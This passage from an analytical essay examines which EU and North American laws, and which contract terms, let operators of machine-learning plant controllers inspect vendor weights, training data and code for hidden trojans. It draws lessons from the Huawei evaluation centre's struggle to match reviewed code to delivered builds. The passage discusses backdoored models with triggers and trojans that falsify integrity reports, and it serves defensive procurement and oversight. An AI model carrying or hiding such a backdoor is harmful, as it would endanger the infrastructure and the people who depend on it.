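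Reading the code is more restricted than testing. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, even if that means disabling a function. A contract may regulate how the purchaser does this but may not prohibit it. The judgment could help owners of machines with suspected lock-out code, like the Polish train operators. It helps less with a suspected trojan that has never activated, because the owner can't yet point to an error.

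A US copyright exemption for good-faith security research, last renewed in October 2024, lets researchers bypass technical locks on devices they have lawfully acquired. It doesn't override a contract in which the buyer promised not to bypass those locks, so an American buyer needs written permission more than a European one does.

### Who gets access under each law

Five instruments matter most for plants in the EU and for the North American grid.

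| Instrument | Who gets access | To what | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems only) | Operator | Instructions for use, with tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| | Certifier, if the law requires one | Training data; the trained model and its parameters as a last resort | Same dates |
| | Authority | Documentation and training data; source code as a last resort | Same dates |
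| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Operator | Security information and updates; warnings of serious security problems | 11 December 2027; warnings since 11 September 2026 |
| | Authority | Internal records of design, production and the handling of vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Operator | The identity of the installed safety software | 20 January 2027 |
| | Authority | Source code or program logic of safety software, on a reasoned request | 20 January 2027 |
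| NIS2 Directive | Authority | The operator's own security measures and records | National laws, due by October 2024 |
| NERC CIP-013 | Operator | Whatever its contracts secure | October 2020 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place first, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The change affects both the developers and the users of AI systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The article numbers below are those of the Act as adopted in 2024, so a buyer who drafts a contract around them should check the current wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks additions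 in green and deletions in red.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act might not treat the cooling plant's controller as high-risk. For plants, the high-risk category mainly covers safety components used in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and safety components of products, such as pressure equipment, that need outside certification. Recital 55 describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect people or the infrastructure but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives the control of fire alarms in cloud computing centres as an example. A data hall can't function without cooling, so on this reading the cooling controller falls outside the category. A separate system that cuts the power when the hall overheats might fall inside it.

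This seems odd, since a trojan in either system could shut down the hall. The Act's formal definition is also broader than the recital and includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A vendor and an operator could reasonably disagree, so they should settle in the contract whether the vendor will treat the controller as high-risk.

If the controller is high-risk, Article 13 entitles the operator to instructions for use, which must include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the vendor tested, circumstances that could affect them and, "when appropriate", relevant information about the training data. A short description would satisfy the last requirement, so the article doesn't entitle an operator to the data themselves.

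Article 15 comes closest to a rule about trojans. It requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against attacks that manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components. The duty falls on the vendor, and the article doesn't specify a test to show that the measures work. The delay is meant to allow time for technical standards, which could specify a test and perhaps a minimum number of queries, but the vendor would still run it.

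Certifiers get much deeper access under Annex VII, including full access to the training data. They can also demand the trained model and its parameters if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Pressure equipment with a high-risk AI system can come under these rules. But a vendor of stand-alone safety software for an electricity or water network assesses its own product, so no certifier sees the weights.

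Article 74 gives authorities access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, and to source code if they need it and their other checks haven't been enough. They must keep what they learn confidential. An operator who finds a suspicious rollout can report it and ask for an investigation, but can't compel one or expect to see the evidence. It's also unclear whether "source code" includes the weights, because Annex VII mentions a model's parameters and Article 74 doesn't.

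Under Article 25, an operator can also gain a right to information by becoming the provider of a high-risk system. A company takes over the provider's duties if it sells such a system under its own name or substantially modifies one. Any supplier of components for the system must then agree in writing to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. An operator that builds its own high-risk controller around a purchased network could therefore demand this information and access from the network's vendor. It would also have to produce the documentation, run the conformity assessment and answer to the authorities itself. This might be worthwhile for a large utility with its own engineers, but is unlikely to be for an operator that only wants to cool one data hall.

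The Act generally doesn't apply even to high-risk controllers that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. An operator buying equipment in 2026 should assume that the contract is its only source of access.

### The other European rules

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product with software that can connect to a network, so it doesn't matter whether the cooling controller counts as a safety component. Vendors must design such products securely, test them regularly and supply free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. They must also draw up a software bill of materials, but they don't have to give it to customers.

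Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products sold earlier. A vendor must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, or about a severe security incident. It must also inform affected customers. Severe incidents include those that could introduce malicious code into a product. If an intruder tampered with a controller in the vendor's systems and the vendor noticed, customers should hear about it even if nobody had used the trigger yet. A vendor might argue that altered weights aren't "code", and no court appears to have decided the point. A contract can remove the doubt by naming weights, training data and rewards.

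The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires that the software necessary for a machine's safety be protected against corruption, and that the machine be able to identify that software at any time in an easily accessible form. The machine must also record evidence of any intervention in the software. These requirements would help an operator notice an unannounced update, but, as with the fingerprints above, a trojan in the same device could falsify what the machine reports.

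The regulation requires outside certification for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It's debatable whether this covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Authorities can ask for the source code or program logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance, but customers can't. The Omnibus amended both this regulation and the AI Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), so a buyer of learned safety equipment for a machine has to read the two together.

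The NIS2 directive requires energy, water and other important companies to manage the security of their supply chains, taking into account each direct supplier's weaknesses and the quality of its products. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and some were late. Authorities can inspect these operators, but the vendor may not be subject to NIS2.

An implementing regulation of October 2024 (2024/2690) requires data-centre service providers, among others, to include certain terms in their supplier contracts where appropriate. These are security requirements, a duty to report incidents, and a right to audit the supplier or receive audit reports. NIS2's definition of a data-centre service includes the facilities for environmental control, so cooling equipment seems to fall within it. An operator could use this in negotiations, because a vendor that refuses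 every form of audit makes it harder for the operator to comply. But a report on the vendor's office network would also count as an audit report, so the contract still has to say that the audit covers the controller's training.

The EU's Data Act, in force for connected products since September 2025, can help an operator obtain logs because it lets users of such products obtain data that their use generates. An operator could get its own plant's readings this way, some of which the vendor may have used for training, but the Act doesn't extend to data from other customers' plants or to the network trained on them.

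### The North American grid standard

CIP-013, a mandatory reliability standard that NERC sets for the North American power grid, requires owners of important grid control systems to have a supply-chain security plan. The plan must include processes for six things, among them getting notice from vendors of incidents and known vulnerabilities, controlling vendors' remote access, and checking the integrity and authenticity of software and updates.

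An integrity check, such as a fingerprint of the weights, would detect a file swap on the way to the utility, but not a trojan that was there before the vendor released the file.

The standard also excludes the terms of a procurement contract, and the vendor's performance under it, from its scope. A utility therefore has to plan to ask for these things, but an auditor won't penalise it if the vendor refuses. This is fair to small utilities with little bargaining power, but it means CIP-013 does almost nothing to make a reluctant vendor grant these requests.

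### The Huawei evaluation centre

The best-documented case of supervised access to a vendor's code comes from British telecommunications. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between the British government and Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the security clearance that the country's intelligence officers hold. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, oversaw the technical work, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

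The centre protected both sides' interests (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). The government judged its new building secure enough for the work, and Huawei approved the building to hold all of the company's source code. The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. In rare cases it could delay sending Huawei the details while British operators protected their networks, and it did so in 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

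In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. These included memory errors in publicly accessible software, weak cryptography and default passwords. The number rose significantly in 2019, which the NCSC attributed to the centre's growing effectiveness and some badly written components. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Reviewers with source code therefore found many ordinary flaws, but these results don't measure how often they would find a deliberately hidden one.

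Matching the reviewed code to the delivered product was very hard. The centre compiles the source code itself and checks that the result is equivalent to the software in British networks. Its first attempt in 2011 failed because Huawei's delivery team had sent only part of the code. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it from 2017. By 2018 the centre had managed a repeatable build of a single product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other versions they didn't have.

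The HCSEC Oversight Board traced the problem to how Huawei compiled its software. Build machines held leftovers from earlier jobs, some tools gave different results from the same input, and components with the same version number could differ significantly. None of this required bad intent, but until Huawei fixed it, nobody could be confident that the code reviewers examined matched the code running in the network.

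By the end of 2019 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had verified eight builds, but its Oversight Board still called the process a bespoke project rather than a normal result of Huawei's engineering. In 2020 Huawei again supplied eight builds that met the criteria, and it committed to supplying such builds for all official releases of its British carrier products from that December.

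The buyer of a learned controller can easily check that the weights in the device match those a laboratory reviewed, because the two files should be identical. Showing that a particular training run produced those weights is harder. As with compiling Huawei's code, untidy machines and tools that give varying results would spoil the attempt. The contract should therefore require the full training environment and one successful repeat of the training before the buyer accepts the controller. Huawei's case suggests that trying to reconstruct the environment afterwards can take years.

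The reports contain several other lessons for a contract:

- Deliveries for review need deadlines with consequences. In 2020, six of the centre's nine requests for hardware arrived late, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), although the delays didn't reduce its effectiveness that year.
- The reviewer must be free to choose what to examine. A contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products in 2020, and the HCSEC Oversight Board objected strongly.
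- Customers should run the same version where they can. In 2019, four operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one.

In 2019, 39 people at the centre completed 42 product evaluations and four larger studies of operators' networks, along with other work, so each product took somewhat less than one specialist-year. The code around a small cooling network should be far simpler than a base station's, but even a month of a specialist's time would add noticeably to the price of a single controller.

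The arrangement had government backing and a vendor that badly wanted to stay in the market. An ordinary plant operator has neither a government's authority nor as much business to offer. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the oversight committee has since ended, and that the responsible department says it has replaced the committee with stronger governance of its own.

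### Vendors' objections

The Huawei centre is a good counterexample to a vendor's claim that no outsider can ever see its code. It held the source code of one of the world's largest equipment makers on premises the company owned. But it doesn't show that every customer should have such access. A vendor with 200 customers can't open its records to 200 sets of auditors, and each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. Having one laboratory review the controller once for all customers reduces both problems.

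The vendor may also worry that a buyer with unlimited queries will use the controller's outputs to train an imitation. The contract can limit the use of those outputs to testing and require the buyer to delete them afterwards. The buyer could still copy the controller, but these terms give the vendor a claim if a suspiciously similar one appears elsewhere.

A vendor may also fear false accusations, with good reason, since most alarms from a statistical test can be false when trojans are rare. The vendor can reasonably insist that a statistical score alone never counts as a defect, that it sees any failing input before publication, and that a third party can reproduce the failure. The operator loses little by accepting these conditions, since a working trigger is much better evidence than a score.

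The objection to frozen versions is harder to answer, because requiring a month's notice for every update would leave a known security hole open for a month. That may be a bigger danger than the small chance that the update contains a trojan. The Cyber Resilience Act will also oblige vendors to fix vulnerabilities without delay. One solution is to keep the network and the surrounding software in separate files, each with its own fingerprint. The vendor can then send an urgent patch that leaves the weights untouched, and the operator can run the five-hour comparison before installing it. The patch could still contain a hand-written switch that fires only on a particular date or needs all ten readings, which the comparison would miss, so an operator might also want a laboratory to read the changed code, even if only after installation.

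Cost is the most common objection and often a fair one. For one small controller, a full laboratory review could cost more than the energy savings that justified the purchase. Operators can share the expense if they all buy the same product and accept the same version, settings and update schedule. An operator that insists on a version trained for its own plant may get slightly better control, but will have to pay for the review alone.
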